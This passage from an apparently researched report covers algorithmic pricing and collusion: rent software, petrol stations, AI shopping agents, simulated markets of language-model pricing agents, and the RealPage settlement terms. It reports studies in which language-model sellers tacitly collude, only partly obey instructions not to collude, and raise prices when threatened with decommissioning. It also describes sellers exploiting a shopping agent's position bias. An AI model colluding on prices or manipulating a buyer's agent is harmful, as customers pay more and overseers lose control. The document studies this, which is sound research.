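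The economists and lawyers Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose analysis appeared on PYMNTS, offer another explanation. An almost full building cannot take many tenants from a competitor that raises its rent, so the competitor gains little from the full building's cooperation. They also say a landlord may have an innocent reason to leave an apartment empty, because demand may be stronger next month and a tenant who signs today will keep paying today's rent. This weakens the case for treating low occupancy as a sign of collusion, but it doesn't by itself explain why occupancy fell as more neighbours adopted the same product.

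*The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, put the cost much higher, at $70 a month per apartment, or 4% of rent, and at $3.8 billion for 2023. The council assumed, rather than tested, that landlords coordinated, relying on an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, and calculated what coordination would cost.

In that draft, a 1% rent increase at one building reduced demand for its apartments by 4.79%, while a 1% increase at every apartment building reduced total demand by 1.93%. In an appendix, CEA (2024) describes interpolating between these two sensitivities using each product's share of apartments. A landlord's most profitable markup, as a share of the rent, is one divided by the sensitivity. If a product has 20% of the apartments, the sensitivity is about 4.22 and the markup is 23.7% of rent, compared with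 20.9% for a landlord acting alone. Coordination then accounts for about 3.6% of the rent, close to the council's national average.

Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised the two sensitivities to about 3.3 and 1.3. In the same rough calculation, the new figures would raise the cost to about 6%, so the revision does not explain why their own $25 estimate is so much lower. The main reason is probably the council's shortcut, which assumes that a group with 20% of the apartments is a fifth as powerful as one that owns them all. Their estimate accounts for where tenants actually go, and seems more reliable. Both estimates leave out any increase at buildings that don't use the software, so the full cost could be higher.

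Landlords who pool data may set different rents simply because they know more about demand. A newer project, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), proposes a way to separate this effect from collusion. It would estimate the range of rents that landlords could set without colluding, however much information they had. Rents above that range would suggest that landlords avoided cutting rents because they expected others to punish a cut.

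### Petrol stations in Germany

The petrol study has a simpler comparison because some stations have no competitors nearby. Many German stations adopted pricing software from a2i Systems. Assad, Clark and colleagues did not know which ones, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices.

According to the abstract that Harrington quotes, adopting the software raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This is hard to explain by efficiency alone, because if the software only predicted demand better, a station with no competitors should have earned more too, and so should a station that adopted before its neighbour.

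Harrington sees the study as showing that his test can work on public data. The study does not establish that the stations had an agreement, since two owners could have bought the software independently and the programs could then have learned not to undercut each other. By January 2026, competition agencies in Brazil and Canada were investigating petrol markets, but no cases had followed.

The result suggests that the last seller to join can matter more than the earlier ones. If A and B use the chair platform, C can still undercut them without the agent reporting it. So prices may change when C joins, even if they did not change when B joined.

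### Why one agent may end up with most of the market

The usual explanation for why users gather around one agent is that an agent that has handled more negotiations can better predict what a seller will accept, which attracts more users and brings in more data. Agranat and Gal (*Fueling Concentration*, 2025) think this data advantage is often overstated, because old data lose value and each extra batch adds less than the one before.

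They are more concerned about bargaining power. An agent that represents many buyers can threaten to take more business elsewhere, so it gets better terms and attracts still more buyers. Its bargaining power can also come from several products combined. In their example, an agent represents 20% of the people buying flashlights, 15% of those buying tomatoes and 10% of those buying mugs. It looks small in each market, but a retailer that sells all three may not want to refuse it. Sellers could likewise use a common agent to get higher prices.

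Agranat and Gal argue from theory and don't measure either effect. But if they are right, more and more of the secret discounts that Stigler expected large buyers to get will pass through a single agent.

A strong buyer's agent can help customers by countering a dominant seller, but it can also push prices too low. Suppose A spends $70 on materials and labour for each chair, and needs another $6 to replace machinery as it wears out. An agent that controls nearly all the orders might refuse to pay more than $72. A accepts because $72 still covers materials and labour, but it stops replacing its machines. Customers get cheap chairs for a few years, then worse chairs or fewer sellers. Agranat and Gal warn that such an agent could also keep the savings instead of passing them on to its users.

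Buyer power also complicates the adoption test, because as more sales go through the agent, its bargaining power may push prices down while its disclosures push them up. If the average price stays the same, the two effects may have cancelled out. A reviewer could look for places where the agent has many sellers but only a small share of purchases, since there it can reveal sellers' discounts to their rivals without much bargaining power.

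Competition law fits this kind of growth poorly. An agent that represents 25% of buyers may fall below the usual threshold for monopoly power and still be able to dictate terms. Agranat and Gal also think it would be wrong to treat users as members of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if they simply chose the service that got them the best deal.

### What the platform earns when prices rise

A platform that takes a commission on sales can earn less when prices rise. In the example with many sellers, a platform that takes 10% earns $480 a week from each seller when chairs cost $80 and each seller sells 60. If the price rises to $100, each seller sells 40 chairs and the commission falls to $400. The sellers' profits rise because they spend less on making chairs, but the platform has no manufacturing costs to cut.

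If customers would buy 60 chairs at either price, the commission would rise from $480 to $600. A platform that charges a percentage commission therefore gains from a price increase only if sales fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. A platform that charges a fixed fee per chair always prefers more sales. A platform that charges sellers a subscription has the strongest reason to raise prices, because each seller now earns $400 more a week and can afford a higher fee.

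A platform that sells its own chairs has another reason to want A's price to rise. Suppose it earns $8 in commission when a customer buys A's chair for $80, but $15 when the customer buys its own. It then earns $7 more from each customer who switches to its chair because A's price rose. The platform can also use its agent to learn what A, B and C are willing to charge, and set its own price just below theirs. Because the platform competes with the sellers, an agreement with even one of them on what both will charge could count as an agreement between competitors.

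A platform can also discourage discounts elsewhere through a price-parity clause, which bars a seller from charging less on other sites. Suppose the platform takes 15% and B sells a chair there for $100, keeping $85. On its own website, B could charge $90 and keep all of it. But under a parity clause, B would also have to cut its platform price to $90, where it would keep only $76.50, less than the chair costs to make. So B leaves both prices at $100.

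FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* argues that AI shopping agents make these clauses more harmful. People rarely compare prices across many sites, but an agent can check them all, so a clause that removes cheaper offers now suppresses more competition. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans such clauses for the large platforms it designates as gatekeepers.

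American courts have been more permissive. California's attorney general sued Amazon in September 2022, alleging that the company penalised sellers who offered lower prices on other sites, which Amazon disputes. In a private case, *Frame-Wilson v. Amazon.com*, a federal court in Washington State has allowed claims about Amazon's pricing provisions to proceed past motions to dismiss, and FBT Gibbons expects the rule of reason to apply. Neither case is about a negotiating agent, but if a platform uses a parity clause, a reviewer can't use the same sellers' prices on other sites as a benchmark, because the clause may have raised those prices too.

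### When the platform and the sellers exploit the same buyer's agent

A platform and its sellers can also harm customers without raising prices. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform, six sellers and an AI shopping agent that chooses a product for the customer. The platform decides how to rank the products, and the sellers decide how much to pay for a prominent position and how much to tailor their descriptions to influence the agent. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error, without communicating.

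Affonso measured the customer's benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When only the sellers learned, the benefit rose by 9.6%, because the platform still ranked products by quality and the better sellers could afford to promote themselves more. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27%, because the platform began to favour sellers who paid for position. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, more than twice the 17.4% fall obtained by adding the two separate effects.

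Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion because the platform and sellers are at different levels of the market. Each profits by exploiting the shopping agent's weaknesses, and the ranking puts the most heavily promoted products where the agent is most likely to choose them. Unlike cartel members, the platform and sellers do not have to resist undercutting each other. Section 1 would not normally apply because there is no agreement.

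Whether sellers' efforts to influence the agent helped or harmed customers depended mostly on the platform's ranking rule. When Affonso fixed the rule in advance, these efforts still helped customers even if payments counted for two-thirds of the ranking. They did harm only when the ranking ignored quality. When Affonso replaced the agent with one that judged only quality and price, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together almost disappeared.

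The size of the effect depends heavily on how Affonso built the shopping agent. Affonso used a formula rather than a language model, and position in the list affected the agent's choices far more than quality or price did. That emphasis on position was based on tests of models such as Claude Sonnet 4, which chose from the top half of a list 77% of the time. A newer model that evaluates the whole list carefully could be much harder to exploit.

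Prices in the simulation followed a fixed formula, so a study of prices and adoption rates would have found nothing wrong. For the chair platform, a reviewer should also record how often the agent passes over the best offer, and whether the seller it chose instead had paid for prominence.

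## Testing language-model pricing agents in simulated markets

The studies of rents and petrol prices concern older pricing software. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have since adopted pricing tools built on generative AI, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). But sellers have adopted language-model agents too recently to produce public price records at scale, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. For now, the best evidence comes from simulated markets, where researchers know the competitive price exactly and can change one condition at a time.

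### The standard test market

Most of these experiments use a market that economists had already built to test simpler learning programs. In Lee's version, four sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each unit costs $1 to supply. In every round the sellers set their prices at the same time, and simulated customers choose one of the four products or buy nothing. A seller's share of the customers is

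q = e^((2 − p) / 0.25) / (S + 1)

Here p is the seller's own price, S is the sum of e^((2 − price) / 0.25) over all four sellers, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. A number smaller than 0.25 would make customers switch more readily in response to price. The seller's profit per potential customer is (p − 1)q.

If a seller raises its price by a cent, it earns a cent more on each sale but loses some customers. The two effects cancel out when

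p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − q)

With four identical sellers, this gives a competitive price of $1.33. Each seller has just under a quarter of the customers, and fewer than 2% buy nothing. A single owner of all four products would lose a sale only when a customer bought nothing, so the share of customers who buy nothing replaces 1 − q. The monopoly price is $2.05, at which about 24% of customers buy nothing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) derives both prices for two sellers, and the same steps work for four.

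A separate copy of a language model runs each seller. Its prompt contains an instruction to maximise the firm's long-run profit, along with the number of sellers, the cost and the permitted price range. The prompt omits the demand formula and any mention of undercutting or cooperation. The models cannot message one another. Before each round, each model receives a table of the last 20 rounds, with all four prices and its own sales and profit. It also receives a plan and an insight that it wrote after the previous round, each up to 40 words long. It has no other memory. Lee ran each market for 200 rounds and measured the last 50.

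The usual summary of the result is the collusion index, which places the sellers' average profit on a scale from competitive to monopoly profit:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In Lee's market, a seller earns about 0.08 at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. If the sellers average 0.17, the index is (0.17 − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08), or 0.75, which means they have captured three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned.

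The index can be low even when prices are high. If all four sellers charge $3, so few customers buy that each seller earns only about 0.03, and the index is about −0.4. The customers who still buy pay more than a cartel would charge. Readers of these studies therefore need to look at the prices as well as the index.

### Why the agents avoid cutting prices

Fish and colleagues were the first to put language models in this market. Their main experiment had two sellers, both run by GPT-4, and lasted 300 rounds. They compared two prompts, and in both they told the agent to put long-run profit first. In one, they added that it should not do anything to "undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

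Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, the two sellers together earned almost as much as a monopolist. A shopkeeper might write either sentence without thinking about collusion, so a reviewer who searches prompts for instructions to collude could miss the wording that led to higher prices.

The agents write down their plans, and those given the first prompt wrote more often about avoiding a price war. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned a simulation to an earlier point, replaced the agent's notes with notes from another run in which the agent had warned against a price war, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

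Fish and colleagues got similar results from GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, so the effect isn't confined to old models. But its strength varies. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76% of runs with the first prompt ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% of runs with the second.

### Hiding a rival's prices and adding sellers

Keppo and colleagues varied what sellers knew about each other. Their main experiments used a small open model from DeepSeek, and each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. When two sellers could each see the other's past prices, they settled at an average of $1.80, 22% above the two-seller competitive price of $1.47. When one seller could see only its own record, the average fell to about $1.58, or 7% above the competitive price.

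In a typical run, the seller that wasn't given its rival's prices settled at $1.60 and stayed there. The other seller tried $1.65, got no response and moved to $1.55 to take some of the first seller's customers. This fits the earlier argument that sellers can't punish a price cut they don't detect.

One seller still saw both prices when the figure fell from 22% to 7%, so the drop does not estimate what a platform could achieve by keeping quotes secret. Keppo and colleagues had no condition in which neither seller could see the other's price.

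Keppo and colleagues also repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini. Prices averaged $2.31 when both sellers had full data and $2.09 when one did not, or 57% and 42% above the competitive price. They read this as a weaker version of the same pattern. But both averages exceed the monopoly price of about $1.92. If both sellers charged $2.31, each would earn about 0.24, barely more than the competitive profit of 0.22. At $2.09, each would earn about 0.32, close to the monopoly profit of 0.34. Hiding the data therefore lowered prices a little but brought profits much closer to what a cartel would earn.

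Adding sellers had a clearer effect, but the published percentages overstate it. Keppo and colleagues compared prices in every market with $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers, and reported prices 36% above it with three sellers, 11% above with four and 3% above with five. But the competitive price falls as sellers join, so the table below gives competitive prices recalculated from the study's demand formula.

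| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that many sellers | Increase over that price | Share of the way to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | 26% |

With three sellers, as in the chair market, prices reached the monopoly level almost exactly. With five, prices never settled. The $1.51 figure is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so the average increase across all sellers was somewhat larger than 15%. Adding a fourth and fifth seller helped customers a good deal but didn't bring prices down to the competitive level.

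### When the cheapest seller wins every order

A seller that charges a few cents more than its rivals loses only some of its customers in the standard market, but it loses the order in the chair market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies markets of the second kind, in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the demand. When sellers in such a market have equal costs, the competitive price is roughly equal to cost, and most of the simpler learning programs tested in the paper eventually reached it.

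Language-model agents that set one price every round, after reading the full record of past prices including their rival's, kept prices well above cost. Bichler and colleagues also tested agents that read a summary of how profitable their own past prices had been, and chose probabilities for different prices instead of a single price. These agents revised their choice only every 25 rounds, and their prices moved towards the competitive level.

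The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from seeing the rival's prices. Bichler and colleagues suggest that a full record makes a shared high price easy to recognise and maintain. In a summary, by contrast, a price rise that the rival didn't match shows up only as a loss. If they are right, a platform that writes "B has offered $85" to A every week gives A's model the kind of record that helps keep prices high.

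Hiding rivals' prices from only one seller didn't restore competition here either. In one mixed market, an agent with the full record set a high price, and an agent that couldn't see that price learned from its own profits how much it could charge and still win the sale. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win some orders, then raised it again. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost.

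*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people. Each participant used a dashboard, much like those sold to online merchants, to write rules for changing a price in response to a rival's. The rules then competed for 50 rounds, with each sale going to the cheaper seller. Most of the features the researchers added to the dashboard, such as a warning about price wars, raised prices. Average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, which matches the rival's price.

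Language models that could reason at length before answering wrote pricing rules that led to substantially higher prices than people's rules. They often chose tit-for-tat, while models without this ability undercut rivals more and ended up with low prices. So there is little reason to expect better models to compete harder. A platform can also affect prices through the tools it gives sellers, without passing any information between them.

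### Different models in the same market

Lee asked whether collusion would continue if sellers bought their agents from different companies. Lee used the cheapest model from each of Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and ran each combination 20 times.

| Sellers' models | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | $1.91 |
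| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | $1.51 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 |

The GPT-5 nano agents gained nothing from high prices, but they weren't competing either. In most runs their prices drifted to around $3 and never settled. In four of the Gemini markets, prices got stuck at $3.00, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents in those markets described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

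Markets with more than one model had an average index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for markets with only one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model came close to the competitive price, but that effect isn't statistically significant once you allow for the seven mixtures Lee tested. Pairing Gemini with Claude gave the highest index of all.

Keppo and colleagues found that mixing pricing programs can help keep prices down if the programs are different enough. When they paired a language model with an older trial-and-error learning program, prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level and never settled. But two sizes of the same language model kept prices 21% above that level. Requiring sellers to use different vendors would therefore not reliably prevent high prices. If a platform instead supplies all the sellers with the same agent, the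 choice of model matters, because four copies of one model can behave very differently from four copies of another.

Lee also measured how the sellers responded to price cuts. Gemini opened at exactly $3.00 in every run and Claude at $2.50. Both lowered their prices over the first 30 rounds and then barely changed them. When a rival undercut them after that, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude 18%.

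In Stigler's theory, sellers keep prices high because they fear rivals will detect a cut and respond. Lee's agents kept prices high even though they rarely responded to cuts. If A and C behaved like this, hearing about B's discount sooner from the chair agent might change little. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, however, worries about a price war did raise the agents' prices. Any test of relayed quotes therefore has to measure whether and how sellers respond to a discount, not assume that they will.

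### Letting the sellers send messages

The sellers in these markets could communicate only through their prices. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers write to one another in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five sellers, who valued each lot of metal at $80, traded with five buyers, who valued it at $100. In each of 30 rounds, buyers posted bids and sellers posted asking prices. When a bid was at least as high as an ask, a trade took place at the midpoint between them. GPT-4.1 ran all ten traders in this experiment, and in half the sessions each seller could send the other sellers a message every round.

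With messages, the sellers asked higher prices, their asking prices became more alike, and their notes contained more plans to coordinate. The average trade price was $90.52, versus $87.71 without messages. But the sellers' total profit was lower, at about $451 instead of $613, so they must have sold fewer lots. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both comparisons, so the rise in asking prices is better established than any change in profit.

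Agrawal and colleagues take $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, everyone could trade at any price from $80 to $100, so an average of $90.52 isn't by itself evidence of collusion. The comparison with the silent sellers is more informative.

The experiment resembles a case in which a platform's agent forwards free text between sellers A, B and C. However, the sellers in the experiment wrote to one another directly and knew their messages would arrive, while a seller talking to a buyer's agent may not know whether its messages will reach a rival.

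### Telling agents not to collude

If prompt wording can raise prices, it might also lower them. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average price in a market with two patient sellers fell from $2.31 to $1.04.

That price is far below the competitive price of $1.47 and just above cost, so each seller would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit. Agents given the instruction priced almost exactly like GPT-5-mini agents told to care only about the current round, whose prices averaged $1.05. The instruction therefore didn't make them compete normally. A firm that noticed the lost profit would have a strong reason to delete the instruction, and Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that an authority might struggle to check whether it was still there.

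In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from written rules against collusion. They used a market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which two firms choose how much of two products to make, and total output determines the price. The firms in the original study had divided the market without exchanging messages, each concentrating on one product. *Institutional AI* gave the firms a written constitution that banned collusion and market division. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without the constitution and 44% with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

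Other researchers have tested warnings instead of bans. Garra told DeepSeek-V3.1 that somebody was monitoring the market. Agrawal and colleagues told sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of any seller it caught colluding.

| Experiment | Instruction to the sellers | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | Avoid collusion | Average price $2.31 | Average price $1.04 |
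| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Written rules against collusion | Severe collusion in 50% of runs | 44% |
| Garra | The market is monitored | 57% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price | 24% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Messages are monitored, and colluders lose their licence | Average trade price $90.52 | $86.24 |

The choice of model doesn't explain the conflict, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Mini. On their five-point collusion scale (0 to 4), GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when it had the rules, while Grok-4 Fast's fell from 3.20 to 2.40. The type of market may matter more. An agent that sets prices can obey a ban on collusion by charging less, but one that chooses quantities may not recognise that making mostly one product, which it might do for ordinary cost reasons, also divides the market.

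An instruction's effect also depends on the other instructions in the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues added a message in which the chief executive threatened to decommission any agent without healthy profit margins. Under this pressure, the average price was $96.26 without monitoring and $96.16 with it, so the warning no longer had a visible effect.

Financial penalties worked better than warnings in two studies. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a program that watched the market, issued warnings and then took at least 35% of an offender's profit for the round. Severe collusion fell to 6% of runs. This probably overstates the benefit, because the program punished firms for the same patterns of output that the researchers counted as collusion. Garra reduced each seller's profit in proportion to how far and how long its price had been above the competitive level, without telling the agents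 why. Prices then ended only 8% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Garra's results come from only seven runs in each condition.

All these instructions went to the sellers' agents. A platform is more likely to instruct its own agent to keep quotes confidential, and the tests of disclosure in negotiations suggest the agent would only sometimes obey.

### An experiment with one agent and three sellers

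The agents in these experiments are mostly separate and post prices that their rivals can see. None of the experiments has a single agent that negotiates with several sellers and passes each one's quotes to the others, as the chair agent does, and there may be no published test of that arrangement.

Liu and colleagues' study has the closest structure, since its agent bargains with three buyers at once. But the agent makes only one sale, so nobody can respond to a discount the following week. Erdogan and colleagues' study is a better template for the treatments. In one of its experiments, a buyer and a seller bargain over a single item, and only one card in the prompts changes, which determines how much each side knows about the other's limit. The researchers can also give full information to only one side.

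A suitable experiment would combine these designs with repeated orders. Three language models could each run a seller of identical chairs that cost $80 to supply. Every week the platform's agent would exchange up to three messages with each seller and obtain a final quote. A simple program would then buy one chair at the lowest quote if that was $100 or less, choosing at random between equal quotes. The competitive price is about $80 and the monopoly price is $100, so if every order goes ahead, the collusion index is (price − 80) / 20. The sellers have equal costs because A's lower cost in the main example gives it little reason to collude. A second round could restore the costs of $70, $80 and $90.

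By default, each seller would learn whether it had won, but not the winning price. If all three quote $100, each expects to lose two weeks out of three, so one lost order is weak evidence that a rival has undercut it. A seller would have to lose eight weeks in a row before the probability of that happening by chance fell below 5%. If the prompts also instruct sellers to value next week's profit at 90% of this week's, the delay formula implies that collusion among three equal sellers can survive a delay of three weeks but not eight. Collusion should therefore fail in this market if winning prices stay secret, but be possible if they are disclosed immediately.

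The treatments would differ in what the sellers learn:

| Treatment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Separate agents | Three agents with no shared memory each deal with one seller |
| Confidential | One agent sees every quote but has an instruction not to reveal them |
| Best offer | The agent tells each seller the lowest rival quote, without a name, before final quotes |
| Named quotes | The agent tells each seller what every rival has quoted before final quotes |
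| Late report | The agent reveals every name and quote only after the week's order |
| Open messages | The agent reveals named quotes and forwards anything else the sellers write |
| False quotes | The agent reveals named quotes, but the figures come from a different run |

Comparing the confidential treatment with separate agents would show whether one agent's access to all the quotes affects prices even when the agent is supposed to keep them secret. The late-report treatment is the most useful for competition law because the report can't help the platform get a better price that week. If it raises later prices, the likely reason is that sellers can see one another's discounts. The false-quote treatment would show whether sellers respond to accurate information or simply to hearing about a rival.

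The platform's agent would be told to pay as little as possible in half the runs, and to earn as much as possible from a 10% commission in the other half. The simulated customer would buy one chair at any price up to $100, so the commission would give the agent a reason to discourage discounts.

The main outcome would be the collusion index over the last 50 of 200 weeks. The researchers should also record each seller's first quote of the week. To see how sellers respond to a discount, they could save a copy of the market at the end and restart it with one seller's quote forced down to $90 for a week. They would count the weeks until the other two sellers cut their prices and the weeks until the market recovers. They should also read the messages for promises that depend on what the other sellers do.

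Twenty runs per treatment may not be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 on the index, which is $4 a chair. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 17 runs per treatment if results vary from run to run as much as they did in Lee's Claude markets, but more than 90 if they vary as much as in the DeepSeek markets.

The sellers' models also need to pass a test of basic competence before the experiment. Each should set a price near $100 when it is the only seller, and near $80 when three sellers compete for a single order and know one another's costs. Keppo and colleagues ran similar checks on their main model, which came within 5% of the correct price in at least 84% of attempts. The test would probably exclude a model like GPT-5 nano, whose drifting prices could hide any effect of the treatments.

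If named quotes lower prices in the first few weeks but the sellers' first quotes then climb towards $100, disclosure helps the buyer at first and harms it later. If prices rise only with open messages, the main danger is what sellers say to one another, and a platform could forward prices without the text. Finding no difference between treatments would be harder to interpret. If sellers ignore the forced discount in every treatment, as Lee's agents usually ignored undercutting, the experiment will show only that these models rarely retaliate, and passing quotes to sellers that do retaliate could still be unsafe.

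## Setting limits on what the agent may use and say

The limits RealPage accepted on its rent-pricing software are a useful starting point for the chair agent. The company and the Justice Department proposed them in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains what harm each term is meant to prevent.

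### RealPage's terms

The most important term stops RealPage's software from using other landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. The software must rely on the landlord's own records and public information, so the landlord with ten apartments coming vacant must now compete without knowing whether a discount is necessary.

Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal give a theoretical reason for such a ban in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*. They compared algorithms that can respond to changes in a rival's demand with algorithms that can't. Sharing demand information made sellers' prices move together more closely, and the effect was stronger when one company designed the algorithm for all of them.

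The ban has two exceptions. RealPage may keep using some survey data collected before 30 September 2024. If a building has less than two years of history, RealPage may also supplement its records with data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. But it can't use the same data for two competing owners in one area, because their software would react to demand in the same way.

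The proposed RealPage judgment also bars the company from showing one landlord's nonpublic data to another through its pricing software, "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age". The Agri Stats settlement, by contrast, allows averages.

Training data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force. Twelve months is the most common lease length, and only about 7% of leases are longer. The age limit stops RealPage from using frequent retraining to feed current rents back into its models. The judgment also allows only one existing model to train on competitors' rents, the one that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.

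The geographic limit stops a model from using competing landlords' records to learn about a local market. RealPage's three existing models are allowed to distinguish between states but not between cities, and any new model trained on such records is not allowed to distinguish between places at all. The department thought state-level effects were unlikely to cause harm because states tend to be larger than local rental markets. But some are not, since the judgment counts the District of Columbia as a state, and all of Rhode Island lies within the Providence metropolitan area.

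RealPage's software also limits how far a recommended rent can move in a day. Suppose it let a rent rise by 5% but fall by only 1%. A busy weekend could push a $2,000 rent to $2,100 in a day, and the software would need five days to bring it back down. Under the settlement, the limits must be the same in both directions, and each landlord must choose them. The software must also let recommendations fall as far below the range of competitors' rents as they can rise above it.

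Landlords must be free to override a recommendation. RealPage may not make refusal difficult, reward landlords for accepting, or reward its own staff for persuading them to accept. It can still offer automatic acceptance if each landlord sets the limits. These terms address the complaint's allegation that landlords had handed over decisions they should have made independently.

The ban on market surveys stops RealPage from collecting nonpublic rents by telephone or email for its pricing software. But under the judgment, an asking rent is public if a manager would give it to "any natural person who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter". Much of what Yardi's callers collected might therefore count as public. The prices CarEdge's AI gets from dealers might also count as public if the same definition applied to cars, although an AI shopper isn't a natural person.

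A monitor chosen by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The government can also inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years but can end after four. During the first five years, the government can ask for more relief if it decides that the terms haven't worked.

### How much will these terms change?

RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. In the company's announcement, its lawyer Stephen Weissman thanked the department for being willing to "bless the legality" of RealPage's product changes. The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin told landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, called the settlement a sham for nearly the same reason, arguing that fixing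 prices with public data is still price fixing.

The most detailed criticism comes from the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition. It points out that the judgment's definition of an "unaffiliated property" is ambiguous. The definition could mean that each landlord's software must ignore every other landlord's private data. It could also mean that the ban covers only the private data of landlords who don't use RealPage's pricing software, which would let the company go on pooling its customers' data. The department's explanation supports the strict reading, since it describes recommendations based only on an owner's own private data and public information. But RealPage has a reason to prefer the loose reading, so a clearer definition would have helped.

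The institute also objects to an exception for "owner inputted data", meaning whatever a landlord finds out about a competitor and types into the software. RealPage can use this data to recommend a rent to that landlord. This is a real gap, and in a concentrated market a landlord may be able to find out a lot. But it is narrower than the institute suggests, because the text bars RealPage from passing the data to another owner or training its models on it. The institute thought the text allowed such training.

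A broader objection is that landlords could still follow a common pricing rule without using any private data. In the institute's example, RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20% increase to everybody, and each landlord raises rents by 10%, confident that competitors have received similar advice.

But that confidence isn't enough to keep rents high, because each landlord could earn more by undercutting the others, as in the earlier example with many chair sellers. The high rents in the institute's example would last only if landlords had an agreement or expected competitors to respond to a cut. Public asking rents could help landlords detect cuts, so the danger remains, but it is smaller than when the software also had access to unadvertised discounts.

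The institute doubts that old training data will make much difference either, because RealPage can combine it with recent public data from the government and companies such as Zillow. The law firm Perkins Coie similarly infers that AI has made old data more valuable and made it easier to identify whose data it is. The Department of Justice addressed eight submissions in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026) and stood by the settlement.

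A later settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments and used RealPage's software, narrows some of these gaps. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in July, describes the proposed terms. Willow Bridge's own pricing software may not use other companies' nonpublic data of any age, even for training. It also may not pool data from different owners whose buildings Willow Bridge manages. If Willow Bridge buys software from another company, the vendor must certify that it meets similar conditions, or Willow Bridge will get a monitor.

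The ban on pooling clients' data is the closest model for a platform that deals with A, B and C, since the sellers compete with each other even though they share an intermediary. The Willow Bridge terms are looser on one point, because the Department of Justice agreed in the proposed judgment that information doesn't become nonpublic merely because people have to pay a subscription for it. Under the same rule, a chair platform could publish sellers' quotes in a paid subscription report and then argue that the quotes were public.

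### What the statutes prohibit

Several states and cities have passed laws on pricing algorithms. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* warns that subtle differences between these laws may cause litigation. One such difference is whether a law covers public data.

| Law | What it prohibits | Does public data count? | Does it cover the chair agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325, in force since January 2026 | Using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an antitrust conspiracy, or while coercing somebody to adopt its recommended price or terms | Yes; it refers to "competitor data" without excluding public data | Possibly, but only an agreement or coercion would break the law |
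| New York's law on rent algorithms, in force since December 2025 | Knowingly or recklessly helping landlords not to compete, or setting rents on the advice of software that combines data from two or more landlords | Yes; it makes no exception for public data | No, only residential rents |
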